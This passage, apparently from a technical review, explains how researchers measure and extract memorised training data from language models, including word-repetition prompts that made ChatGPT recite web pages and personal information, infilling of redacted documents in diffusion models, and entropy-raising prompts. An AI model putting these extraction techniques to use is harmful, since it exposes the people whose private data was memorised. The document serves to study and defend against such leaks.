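A tester with access to the model's probabilities can compute *p<sub>z</sub>* exactly without generating any text. They feed in the prefix followed by the true suffix, and a single forward pass gives the probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens gives *p<sub>z</sub>*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that this is faster than a greedy test, which has to generate the continuation one token at a time.

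The result depends on the decoding rule. Many of these studies use top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If any token of the true suffix falls outside the top 40, the whole suffix has a probability of zero.

### How many attempts does extraction take?

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* turns this probability into a definition of extraction. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent queries with its prefix have a probability of at least *p* of producing the exact suffix at least once. By the same arithmetic as for pass@k, this requires

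$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$n\log(1-p_z)\le\log(1-p)$$

Since log(1 − *p<sub>z</sub>*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The paper illustrates this with a passage that Pythia 12B, an open model, had memorised. For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the true token was always the most probable. The 37th was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different token and continued with different text. Had it chosen the right token there, it would have completed the passage, because every later token of the true suffix ranked first. A greedy test therefore records a failure, but top-*k* sampling produces the whole suffix in 16.2 percent of runs. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, the formula gives

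$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.1}{\log 0.838}\approx 13.03$$

so a user needs 14 queries.

Such cases are common enough to change the totals. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 percent from Pythia 12B. With no limit on the number of queries, sampling could extract 9.04 and 16.07 percent respectively. The gap grew with model size, from 7.7 to 13 percentage points, although the ratio fell from about seven to about five. In a test on phone numbers, the gap also widened as the numbers appeared more often in the training data.

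These maximum rates include passages that would take an enormous number of queries to extract, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. With few queries, the greedy test overstates the risk. If a passage counts only when a user has at least a 50% chance of extracting it, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes about 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but a lower rate under the (*n*, *p*) definition for every number of queries tested. A developer who ran only the greedy test would wrongly pick GPT-Neo 1.3B as the safer model.

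With enough queries, a model might produce text by luck. To check this, the researchers tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails that were not in its training data. With 500,000 queries per email and a required 90 percent chance of success, the model could generate the suffixes of 0.3 percent of these emails, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset, so they did not closely match Enron's business correspondence, but the gap is too large for luck to be the main explanation.

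The paper deliberately recommends no values for *n* and *p*. A developer might tolerate a model that readily recites stock phrases but not one that outputs a phone number after a thousand attempts, especially since an attacker can check a number by calling it. The number of queries still needs some limit, and Cooper and colleagues require one in their stricter definition. They consider a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>. It may still be far more probable than comparable unseen text, which would be evidence of memorisation. But a 95 percent chance of generating it requires about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> queries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

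### Counting near-copies

An exact-match rule rejects a continuation that differs from the original by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using LLaMA 1 13B and a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation, with a probability of 14.8 percent, ends in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. The exact text has a probability of 14.3 percent, and a third version, two edits away, has 6.7 percent, but a reader would recognise all three as the same sentence.

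To count near-copies, a tester has to choose a measure of distance and the largest distance that still counts as a near-copy. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences have different tokens. The Levenshtein distance, which is usually fairer, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If a model adds a comma near the start of a 50-token suffix, every later token moves along by one place. The Hamming distance could then be almost 50, while the Levenshtein distance is 2, for the added comma and the token that it pushes off the end.

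The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all suffixes within the limit ε:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon}=\sum_{v:\,\text{dist}(v,z)\le\varepsilon}\Pr(v\mid\text{prefix})$$

Computing this sum exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token sequences lie within a Hamming distance of 2 of the original, and each would need its own forward pass.

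Sampling is the obvious alternative, but it also takes too much computation for large studies. If near-copies of a passage have a total probability of 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the total is 0.1 percent, the usual minimum in these studies, a reliable estimate for a single passage takes about 100,000 samples, which would produce about 100 near-copies and a standard error of around 10 percent of the estimate.

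### Decoding-constrained beam search

Cooper and colleagues avoid most of this work by looking only at the most promising continuations. Beam search, the decoding method they adapt, keeps several partial continuations at once, where greedy decoding keeps one. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the 50-token prefix and find the 40 most probable next tokens. Rescale their probabilities to add up to one, as top-*k* sampling does.
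2. Keep the 20 most probable of these as the first tokens of 20 partial continuations.
3. Extend each partial continuation by each of its 40 most probable next tokens. This gives up to 800 candidates, and the probability of each is the product of its token probabilities so far.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the continuations have 50 tokens, but keep all 800 candidates at the end.
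6. Select the candidates within five edits of the true suffix and add up their probabilities.

The total is a guaranteed minimum. It can't be too high, because each probability is exact and no continuation is counted twice, but it may be too low, because the search can discard a near-copy. Calculating it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* sentence, the total is 71.6 percent, five times the probability of the exact text.

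The search works well for memorised text because such text stays close to the model's first choices. To reach a probability of 0.1 percent, a 50-token continuation has to average 0.87 per token. Any token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten such tokens would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1 percent, so it can contain at most nine. This argument applies only to individual continuations. If the probability is spread over thousands of near-copies that are each very unlikely, the search may find few of them. For one *Gatsby* passage, the search recovered 89 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

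A variant of the search discards partial continuations that can no longer finish within the limit of five edits. For the Hamming distance, it drops a continuation at the sixth mismatch, since later tokens can't undo earlier mismatches. For the Levenshtein distance, later tokens can realign with the true suffix, so it compares the partial continuation with every beginning of that suffix and drops it only if even the closest is more than five edits away. Discarding these continuations leaves more room for useful candidates, and the search can stop early if none remain.

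Cooper and colleagues ran four tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The rows of the table show how close a copy had to be. The probabilistic tests counted a passage if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing such a copy.

| | Greedy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

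The standard test, in the top left corner, found less than a quarter of the passages that the most permissive test found. All the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, so the looser criteria were not just counting good guesses as memorised text.

The differences were greater for *The Great Gatsby*. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages passed the near-verbatim test but failed the exact one, compared with 76 in Llama 2 7B. Four-fifths of the 1,606 had an exact-match probability of zero. For one of these, the model had a 78 percent chance of producing a near-copy, but it almost always put a space after a dash where the book has none, so an exact test would have shown no risk. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions with different punctuation, but they did not test this.

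As Llama 2 models get larger, the exact wording of *Gatsby* accounts for a smaller share of the near-verbatim probability. For OLMo 2 models and Wikipedia text, that share rises slightly with model size but remains very low. A correction factor for converting exact counts into near-verbatim ones would therefore have to be worked out separately for each model and text.

No single edit tolerance suits every purpose. Five edits in 50 tokens hardly matter to a publisher whose novel a model reproduces, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless to an attacker. Even a generous tolerance can miss text that a model has only partly encoded. Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that greedy generation followed by exact matching leaves around 90 percent of partially memorised training data unexamined.

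### Models that do not write from left to right

All the extraction tests above assume that a model continues text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. It can use text on both sides of a gap. A prefix followed by 50 masks is therefore only one of many ways to test what it has memorised.

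Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the (*n*, *p*) definition to any pattern of masks. A passage counts as extractable if, given the visible tokens, *n* queries have a probability of at least *p* of filling every mask correctly at least once. In a single run with *N* steps, the probability of success is

$$p_z=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\ \prod_{i\in\Delta_k}\Pr(z_i\mid\text{tokens visible before step }k)$$

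where Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of positions that the model fills in step *k*. Because the order can differ between runs, a single calculation no longer gives the answer. Luo and colleagues average over several runs instead.

The number of steps also matters, because the model chooses tokens filled in the same step independently of each other. Suppose two masks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills both at once, it writes "New York" only a quarter of the time, and sometimes writes "New Angeles". If it fills one first, it can use that word to choose the second, and it writes "New York" half the time.

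Luo and colleagues prove that splitting a diffusion model's generation steps more finely never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that the order stays fixed and additional correct context never hurts prediction. Their experiments are consistent with this. The finest split generates one token at a time, as a left-to-right model does. When they gave both kinds of model only a prefix, diffusion models leaked less personal information than left-to-right models.

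Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that this comparison underestimates the risk because it ignores the text after the gap. They tested two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 100-token passages with 50 tokens visible. The visible tokens were at the beginning, at the end, in the middle, split between the two ends, or scattered at random. Showing the models both ends extracted up to three times as many exact passages as showing them only the beginning.

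They also considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, for example from a court release, and asks the model to fill in the blacked-out details. This attack recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal information as prompting with a prefix. LLaDA recovered 40.5 percent of email addresses this way, while LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9 percent with greedy decoding from the prefix alone.

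But LLaDA was given the text on both sides of each address, while LLaMA-2 was given only the text before it. An attacker can give a left-to-right model some benefit from the later text by sampling many candidate addresses and keeping the one that makes the whole passage most probable. With that method, LLaMA-2 again did better than LLaDA. So the evidence doesn't show that either kind of model is safer in general.

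Wang and Asokan also had to create the memorisation they measured, because they could not get the diffusion models' original training data. They trained all the models for five passes over new datasets, such as 10,000 Enron emails. Their figures show which prompts recover the most from data a model was trained on repeatedly, but can't be used to estimate how much of its pretraining data an ordinary diffusion model would reveal.

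## How much training data can be recovered in total?

The tests in the previous section begin with passages that the tester already has. Someone without the training data has to generate a great deal of text and then find out which parts are copies. The first large attempt, on OpenAI's GPT-2, confirmed about 600 copied passages. The count could be this low either because the model reproduced little of its training data or because the researchers could check little of the output.

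### Six hundred passages from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 to generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, and another third from five to ten tokens of web text. For the rest, the temperature fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The high temperature produced varied openings, and the lower one then let the model continue a memorised passage without departing from it.

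Nobody could look up 600,000 samples by hand, so the researchers had to guess which ones were copies. Picking the samples that GPT-2 rated most probable worked badly, because the model also gives high probabilities to the same phrase repeated over and over. Only nine of 100 candidates chosen this way from the empty-prompt samples were copies. It worked better to pick text that was easy to predict for GPT-2 but not for a cruder program, such as the ordinary file compressor zlib. Zlib shrinks repetitive text very well, so text that is easy for GPT-2 but hard to compress may be a copy. With this comparison, 59 of 100 candidates from the empty-prompt samples were copies, as were 67 of 100 from the samples that continued web text.

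The team ranked each of the three kinds of sample in six ways and took 100 candidates from each ranking. They searched for all 1,800 on Google, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. After removing duplicates, they had 604 samples copied from the training data. These included the contact details of 16 private individuals and random strings of characters that occurred in only one training document.

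Even if all 604 samples were copies from beginning to end, they would amount to about 600 kilobytes, or 0.0015 percent of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text. But Carlini and colleagues called their result an "extremely loose lower bound". They had inspected only 0.3 percent of their samples, and they knew other prompts might have recovered more. For example, GPT-2 correctly continued π for 25 digits when the prompt contained only the first few digits, and for 799 when the prompt also named the number.

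Tests that gave models the true openings of training passages suggested that many models had memorised around 1 percent of their training data. Nasr and colleagues set out to explain why an outsider's prompts had appeared to recover much less. Those prompts might be far less effective than true openings, or they might already produce plenty of training data that researchers had no practical way of recognising.

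### Searching terabytes for copies

To separate these explanations, Nasr and colleagues began with nine open models whose training data was public. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and used a program to check the output for text copied from the training data.

Reading through the whole training set for every query would take far too long, so the researchers built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To check whether "nan" occurs in the word, a program looks at the middle of the list and discards the half that can't contain it. It repeats this until it reaches "nana", which begins with "nan". Each step halves the list, so searching a trillion positions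 takes only about 40 steps.

The program counted text as copied only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. To choose that length, the researchers measured how much text RedPajama, one of the largest training sets, shared by chance with news articles written after its creation. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded matches that contained very little information, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

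A much shorter limit would have counted many coincidental matches. ChatGPT once wrote "I mean, it was dark, but", a ten-token phrase that occurs in the comparison data but that anyone might write. Cooper and colleagues later found that, on Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token suffixes from outside its training data about 24 percent as often as suffixes from inside it.

The 50-token rule is much safer, but the news test shows only that journalists rarely write the same 50 tokens by chance. A language model might produce a chance match more often when the text is predictable, such as an alphabetical list of countries. The totals also depend on the limit, but Nasr and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order with limits of 40 or 100 tokens.

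For models whose developers had not released the training data, they then combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte substitute. The suffix array that indexed this text took up 45 terabytes, so they searched it in 32 pieces. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

The table shows some of the results from a billion tokens of output per model.

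| Model | Text searched for copies | Copied share of output | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | its training data | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | its training data | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| RedPajama 7B | its training data | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | substitute | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| Falcon 7B | substitute | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Mistral 7B | substitute | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
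| LLaMA 65B | substitute | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |

The last column counts overlapping sequences, so it overstates the number of separate passages. A copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 sequences of 50 tokens, one starting at each of its first 51 tokens. GPT-Neo 6B's copied share comes to 2.2 million tokens, enough for at most 44,000 separate passages of 50 tokens. GPT-2's 165,628 sequences are therefore not directly comparable with the 604 samples from 2020, and they also come from more than six times as much generated text.

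For models with undisclosed training data, a low count might only mean that the substitute collection contains little of what the model was trained on. That is unlikely to explain the difference between Falcon and Mistral, because the substitute includes part of Falcon's own training data. (The paper's discussion of this comparison has the two models the wrong way round.)

### Why the rate and the total can disagree

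The rate of copying measures how often a model recites its training data. The total that can be recovered also depends on how many different passages the model can recite. A model that always recited the same licence agreement would have a very high rate of copying but reveal almost none of its training data.

Take two invented models. Model A recites in 2 percent of its outputs and has memorised 1,000 passages. Model B recites in 1 percent and has memorised 10,000. If each model recites all its passages equally often, the number of different passages a tester can expect to find is:

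| Outputs generated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 181 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,321 |

Model A looks worse in the short test, but by the end of the long one it has nothing new to reveal.

Pythia 1.4B and GPT-Neo 6B showed a similar pattern. Pythia output training data about twice as often, and after a billion tokens it had produced more distinct training text. In much longer runs it increasingly repeated the same text and GPT-Neo overtook it, so a short test would rank the two models in the wrong order.

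### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

GPT-Neo 6B was still producing new passages of training data at a nearly constant rate after generating several hundred billion tokens. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a way to estimate the total from a limited amount of output.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. In mark-and-recapture, they catch and mark *N* fish, release them, and later catch *K* fish, of which *L* have marks. The estimated population is

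$$\frac{NK}{L}$$

If they mark 100 fish and later find 20 marked ones in a catch of 100, they estimate that the lake holds 500.

The formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. In an invented example where this is false, a lake has 100 bold fish that swim into every net and 900 shy ones, a tenth of which are caught each time. The first catch has 190 fish. The second also has 190, of which about 109 are marked: all 100 bold fish and nine shy ones. The formula estimates that the lake has 331 fish, when it has 1,000. Language models reproduce some passages far more readily than others, so mark-and-recapture similarly underestimates how many training passages can be recovered from them.

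The Good–Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does not need this assumption. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. In another invented example, a model has recited 20 times. Eight passages appeared once, three appeared twice and one appeared six times. If *N* is the number of recitations and *N*₁ the number of passages seen exactly once, then

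$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{8}{20}=0.4$$

This works because each of the 20 recitations can be treated as the newest and compared with the other 19. Eight of them have a passage that appears in none of the others, so the next recitation should have about an 8 in 20 chance of producing a new passage.

To forecast further ahead, the researchers simulated more recitations one at a time, updating the counts after each. If the 21st recitation in the example is new, nine passages have appeared once and the chance of another new passage becomes 9/21, or 43 percent. If it repeats one of the eight passages seen once, the chance falls to 7/21, or 33 percent. The researchers also smoothed the counts because estimates for rare passages are erratic.

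The forecasts were still much too low. Using a billion generated tokens, the method predicted that about 3.6 million different sequences could be extracted from GPT-Neo 6B. The team then generated 500 times as much text and found over 30 million. Three other estimators from ecology and statistics did worse, predicting between 2.3 and 2.5 million.

The Good–Turing formula estimates the combined probability of all unseen passages but not their number. The 40 percent in the example could belong to ten passages with a chance of 4 percent each or to 4,000 with a chance of 0.01 percent each. A passage that a model outputs once in a hundred billion tokens will probably not appear in the first billion, and enough such passages can add up to a large total. For GPT-Neo 6B, the estimate became reliable only after the team had extracted about 500 million examples, counting repeats. With less data, it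 is best treated as a minimum. The yardstick's second condition is that the error be known, and researchers know its direction but not its size.

### Do the two kinds of test find the same passages?

Nasr and colleagues also compared their results with those of an earlier study that ran the discoverable-extraction test on GPT-Neo 6B. The table shows which passages each method recovered.

| | Greedy continuation of the true opening succeeded | It failed |
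|---|---|---|
| Recovered with Wikipedia snippets | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not recovered with Wikipedia snippets | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The snippets were chosen without any particular passage in mind, yet they recovered just over a third of the passages that the greedy test found. This is the best evidence that earlier researchers had mainly lacked a way to check their results. The snippets were still less effective as prompts than the passages' true openings, since almost two-thirds of those passages had not appeared after several hundred billion tokens.

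The greedy test also missed 618 passages that the snippets recovered, 11 percent of the passages found by either method. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these misses. This fits the Pythia example in the previous section, where greedy decoding departed from the passage because one of the passage's tokens ranked second.

The two methods found 1,799 passages in common. From this overlap, the fish formula gives a rough estimate of about 6,700 passages in total, including those both methods missed, compared with the 5,628 that at least one method found. The true total is probably higher, because passages with many copies in the training data are easier to recover by either method. These figures can't be scaled up to the whole training set, because 30 percent of the passages in this sample are discoverable, which is unusual.

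### Ten thousand passages for $200

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) at first looked like the safest model in the study. When the researchers gave it random snippets to continue, only 0.02 percent of its output was copied, compared with 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model not tuned for conversation.

The word-repetition prompts described in the first section made ChatGPT produce training data about 150 times as often. The team extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. Several hundred were over 1,000 characters long, and the longest, from a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9 percent contained personal information that also appeared in the comparison data.

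Given the openings of 1,000 of the longest recovered passages, the instruct model completed 75 percent of them word for word, compared with 3.5 percent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour had revealed little of what it had memorised, because training for conversation had made the passages harder to extract without removing them.

The count of 10,000 depends on the nine-terabyte collection that the team used in place of OpenAI's unreleased training data. With only 200 gigabytes of that collection, they would have recognised slightly less than a fifth of the copies. The number of matches rose so regularly with the size of the collection that the team could predict the full result from a quarter of the data. If the trend continued, doubling the collection would add only about 20 percent to the number of matches.

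A manual check suggested that the collection was missing more than the forecast 20 percent. The researchers searched Google for the text of 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had recognised only 70. Part of the difference arose because the manual check also accepted nearly verbatim matches. But the forecast also assumed that new data would resemble the old, and a search engine covers many kinds of pages that the four collections may lack. A matching web page is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match in the actual training data, although long exact copies are hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text.

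The team clearly had not come close to extracting everything that a larger budget could have recovered. Over 93 percent of the extracted passages had appeared only once, which by the Good–Turing formula means that roughly four out of five further recitations would have been new. Their simulation gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but they advised against relying on this figure because they had far too little data.

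Instead, the researchers assumed that new sequences would keep appearing in ChatGPT's output roughly as they had in GPT-Neo 6B's. This gave an estimate of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of training text. The assumption is weak because the two models had different developers and training data, and the researchers used different prompts on them. They also had less than a thousandth as many examples from ChatGPT as the Good–Turing estimate had needed for GPT-Neo. The conversion into bytes is also imprecise, because the paper gives a total of nearly a gigabyte for GPT-Neo too, although it reports only somewhat more than 30 million sequences for that model. The gigabyte figure for ChatGPT is therefore a guess about what could have been extracted with more money, and is much less certain than the finding of 10,000 passages.

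The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment and reports extracting thousands of training examples from popular proprietary models, including ChatGPT. The totals in this section come from models available in 2023 or earlier, so they can't be applied to the production models of autumn 2026, which have different training data and safeguards.

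### What developers report about newer models

Google has published memorisation rates for several newer models. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its researchers ran the discoverable-extraction test on more than 700,000 training documents, with the usual 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They report a much lower rate than for earlier models and found no personal information in the copied text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has similar findings for a family of open-weight models. Both reports show the decline in charts with logarithmic axes, so the exact rates are hard to read.

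These rates are not comparable with the shares of copied output in the table above, because Google's tests prompt models with the real openings of training passages, while Nasr and colleagues used snippets with no set continuation. Exact matching also misses more of what newer models memorise. Counting near-copies as well multiplied the rate by about 1.5 for the first Gemma models, 14 for Gemini 1.5 and 24 for Gemma 3.

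A low rate of memorisation can still mean a large total. Suppose a hypothetical developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens, or 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each, and a representative test finds that it has memorised 0.01 percent of them, or ten million passages. If the next model has half the rate but four times as much training text, the total doubles. Google's samples can't simply be scaled up this way, because they are spread across different collections of text and may not match the proportions used in training.

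The strongest result is for *VaultGemma* (2025), a model that Google trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can influence the model. The researchers found no exact copies in about a million samples, although the same test detected memorisation in every Gemma version trained without differential privacy. The true rate of exact copies is therefore probably below three in a million for that mix of text and that kind of prompt, though other prompts might still recover some training data.

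Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rate. It says that the developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of recitation, but gives no measurement of how well this worked.

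## Why do some strange prompts make a model recite its training data?

In 2023, ChatGPT recited web pages when users asked it only to repeat a word, although the prompt contained none of the recited text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this sudden change of subject to how the model's attention works. They studied open-weight models because they needed to inspect and change the numbers inside.

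### Attention and the first token

In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers from every token's hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*. The softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output depends on the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

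Here *d* is the length of the queries and keys. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the token "it" might give most of its weight to "dog", which brings information about the dog into "it". A token can't attend to anything after it, so the first token can attend only to itself. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The attention weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Models tend to put the spare weight on the first token, which is usually a marker that opens every text. Researchers call this an attention sink. According to Yona and colleagues, earlier work found that sinks help models write fluently, probably because the first token absorbs spare attention while adding little to the output.

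A small experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) supports the idea that the first token collects spare attention weight. Researchers trained the same eight-layer model in two ways. When trained to predict at every position, the model gave the first token 31.6 percent of its attention on average. When trained to produce only the final answer, it gave the first token 4.9 percent, and its recall was about the same. A model that predicts at every position needs somewhere harmless to put its attention each time. But one of the three models trained this way gave the first token only 8.9 percent, so this training doesn't always produce a strong sink.

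### How a repeated word imitates an opening token

Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates its attention sink in two stages. In the first layer, a token's own query and key are nearly at right angles, so most tokens attend mainly to others. The first token can attend only to itself, so after this layer it contains only its own value, which marks it as the opening token. A single neuron (a unit that responds to one pattern in the hidden state) then separates marked tokens from the rest.

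In the second layer, two other neurons respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the token's hidden state. Attention heads in later layers then give that token a lot of weight.

A long run of one word sets off the same process. Suppose the text has *k* ordinary tokens followed by *n* copies of "poem". In the first layer, all the copies have the same value *v*, because the model encodes position in the queries and keys but not in the values. If the last copy gives a total weight of β to the ordinary tokens, its output is

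$$(1-\beta)\,v+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j,\qquad \beta=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\le\frac{k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where δ is a constant that limits how unequal the weights can be. As *n* grows, β shrinks towards zero and the output approaches *v*, which is exactly what a single "poem" with nothing before it would produce.

With four ordinary tokens and equal weights, β is 29 percent after ten copies and 0.4 percent after a thousand. If each ordinary token gets 20 times the weight of each copy, β is still 7 percent after a thousand. Such differences in weight may partly explain why the number of repetitions needed before a sink appears ranged from 450 for LLaMA 1 to 4,000 for Llama 3.

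Yona and colleagues prove that this convergence continues through the whole model. Informally, as the number of repetitions grows, the final hidden state of the last copy approaches that of the same token on its own. In the limit, the model would choose its next token as if its entire input had been "poem", so the instruction to keep repeating the word would have no effect.

The theorem doesn't give the number of repetitions needed, and real models accept only a limited amount of text. But in Llama 2, after 500 repetitions of each of four test words, the first layer's output was already close to its output for the word alone.

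### Why single-token words worked on ChatGPT

The mechanism may explain the finding that only single-token words caused ChatGPT to diverge. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "bites" into "bit" and "es", so repeating "bites" produces an alternating sequence. The average then mixes the two tokens' different values and matches neither.

This is an inference, because ChatGPT's weights are not public and Yona and colleagues studied the mechanism only in open models. The rule also does not hold strictly in Llama 2. Repeating "dust", a single token, did not produce a sink, while some pairs of different tokens did. The pairs worked because one attention head handles a group of tokens in a similar way. A filter that looks for one repeated word would miss such pairs.

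### Testing and repairing the mechanism

To check that the suspected neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero, which made the hidden states much smaller for both the opening token and repeated tokens. The researchers had picked the neurons partly for this effect, but it is still striking that removing one or two neurons out of thousands was enough in each of the four models. The explanation of how the first layer marks the opening token applies only to Llama 2, because the other models' first layers behaved differently.

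The proposed repair leaves the first token alone, because switching the neurons off completely would also remove the useful sink there. It records how active one sink neuron is at the second token, where no sink should form, and copies that value to every later position. Repeated words can then no longer trigger the neuron.

The researchers also checked whether the repair harmed performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

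| Benchmark | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, but Mistral got worse on all five tests. They demonstrate the repair with a few examples but don't report how often it works.

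The yardstick's fourth condition is a cause confirmed by intervention. These experiments largely meet it for the oversized hidden states, partly meet it for divergence, and do not meet it for recitation. Yona and colleagues' main example of a leak comes from Pythia 12B, which started explaining 3D printing after a run of the word "as". They call the output a rephrasing of a web page in the training data, but its wording differs from the page's throughout, and any model that had learned how 3D printing works could have written it.

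Newer models may resist repeated-word prompts. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an automated scan in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, passed 254 of 256 repeated-word tests. The result doesn't show whether the model lacks the weakness or has learned to stay on task despite it.

### Entropy before recitation

Most divergence does not lead to recitation. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave Llama 2 70B 500 prompts that each asked it to repeat a token. It stopped repeating in 78 percent of cases, but usually produced meaningless text. To find out what was different about the cases where it recited, they measured the model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token:

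$$H=-\sum_{u}p_u\log_2 p_u$$

The entropy is 1.30 bits in the first section's example, where the probabilities are 0.6 for "door", 0.3 for "window" and 0.1 for "letter". If a model considers 100 tokens equally likely, the entropy is 6.64 bits. Ko and colleagues report that entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model began to recite. Other kinds of divergence sometimes raised entropy too, but not as much or for as long.

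They describe this spike as necessary but not sufficient, because recitation did not seem to happen without a spike, but many spikes occurred without recitation. To test the connection, they designed prompts that kept the model's entropy high and compared them with other prompts that require no knowledge of the training data. The table shows the percentage of 500 responses that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied exactly from public training collections.

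| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Designed to raise entropy | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

The high-entropy prompts were clearly the most effective, although more than three-quarters of the responses contained no exact copy. Three aligned models gave exact copies in 2.8 to 6.0 percent of responses, and only after the researchers retrained them to weaken their safeguards. The paper's introduction gives rates of 18.8 and 10.6 percent for two of these models, but those figures include copies with up to ten wrong tokens.

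The evidence that a spike is necessary is weaker. Ko and colleagues compared the average entropy over the five tokens before a recited passage with the average over the first five tokens of responses without recitation. With random-token prompts, the averages were 6.64 and 6.10 bits, a small difference. With Wikipedia snippets and a retrained model, they were 7.21 and 3.81 bits. Part of the gap may come from measuring at different positions in the text. An average also can't show that a spike preceded every recitation.

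The claim about high entropy can't cover all recitation, because a model given the true opening of a memorised passage can often continue it with high confidence from the first token. High entropy may matter only when nothing in the prompt points to a particular passage.

### What the two studies leave open
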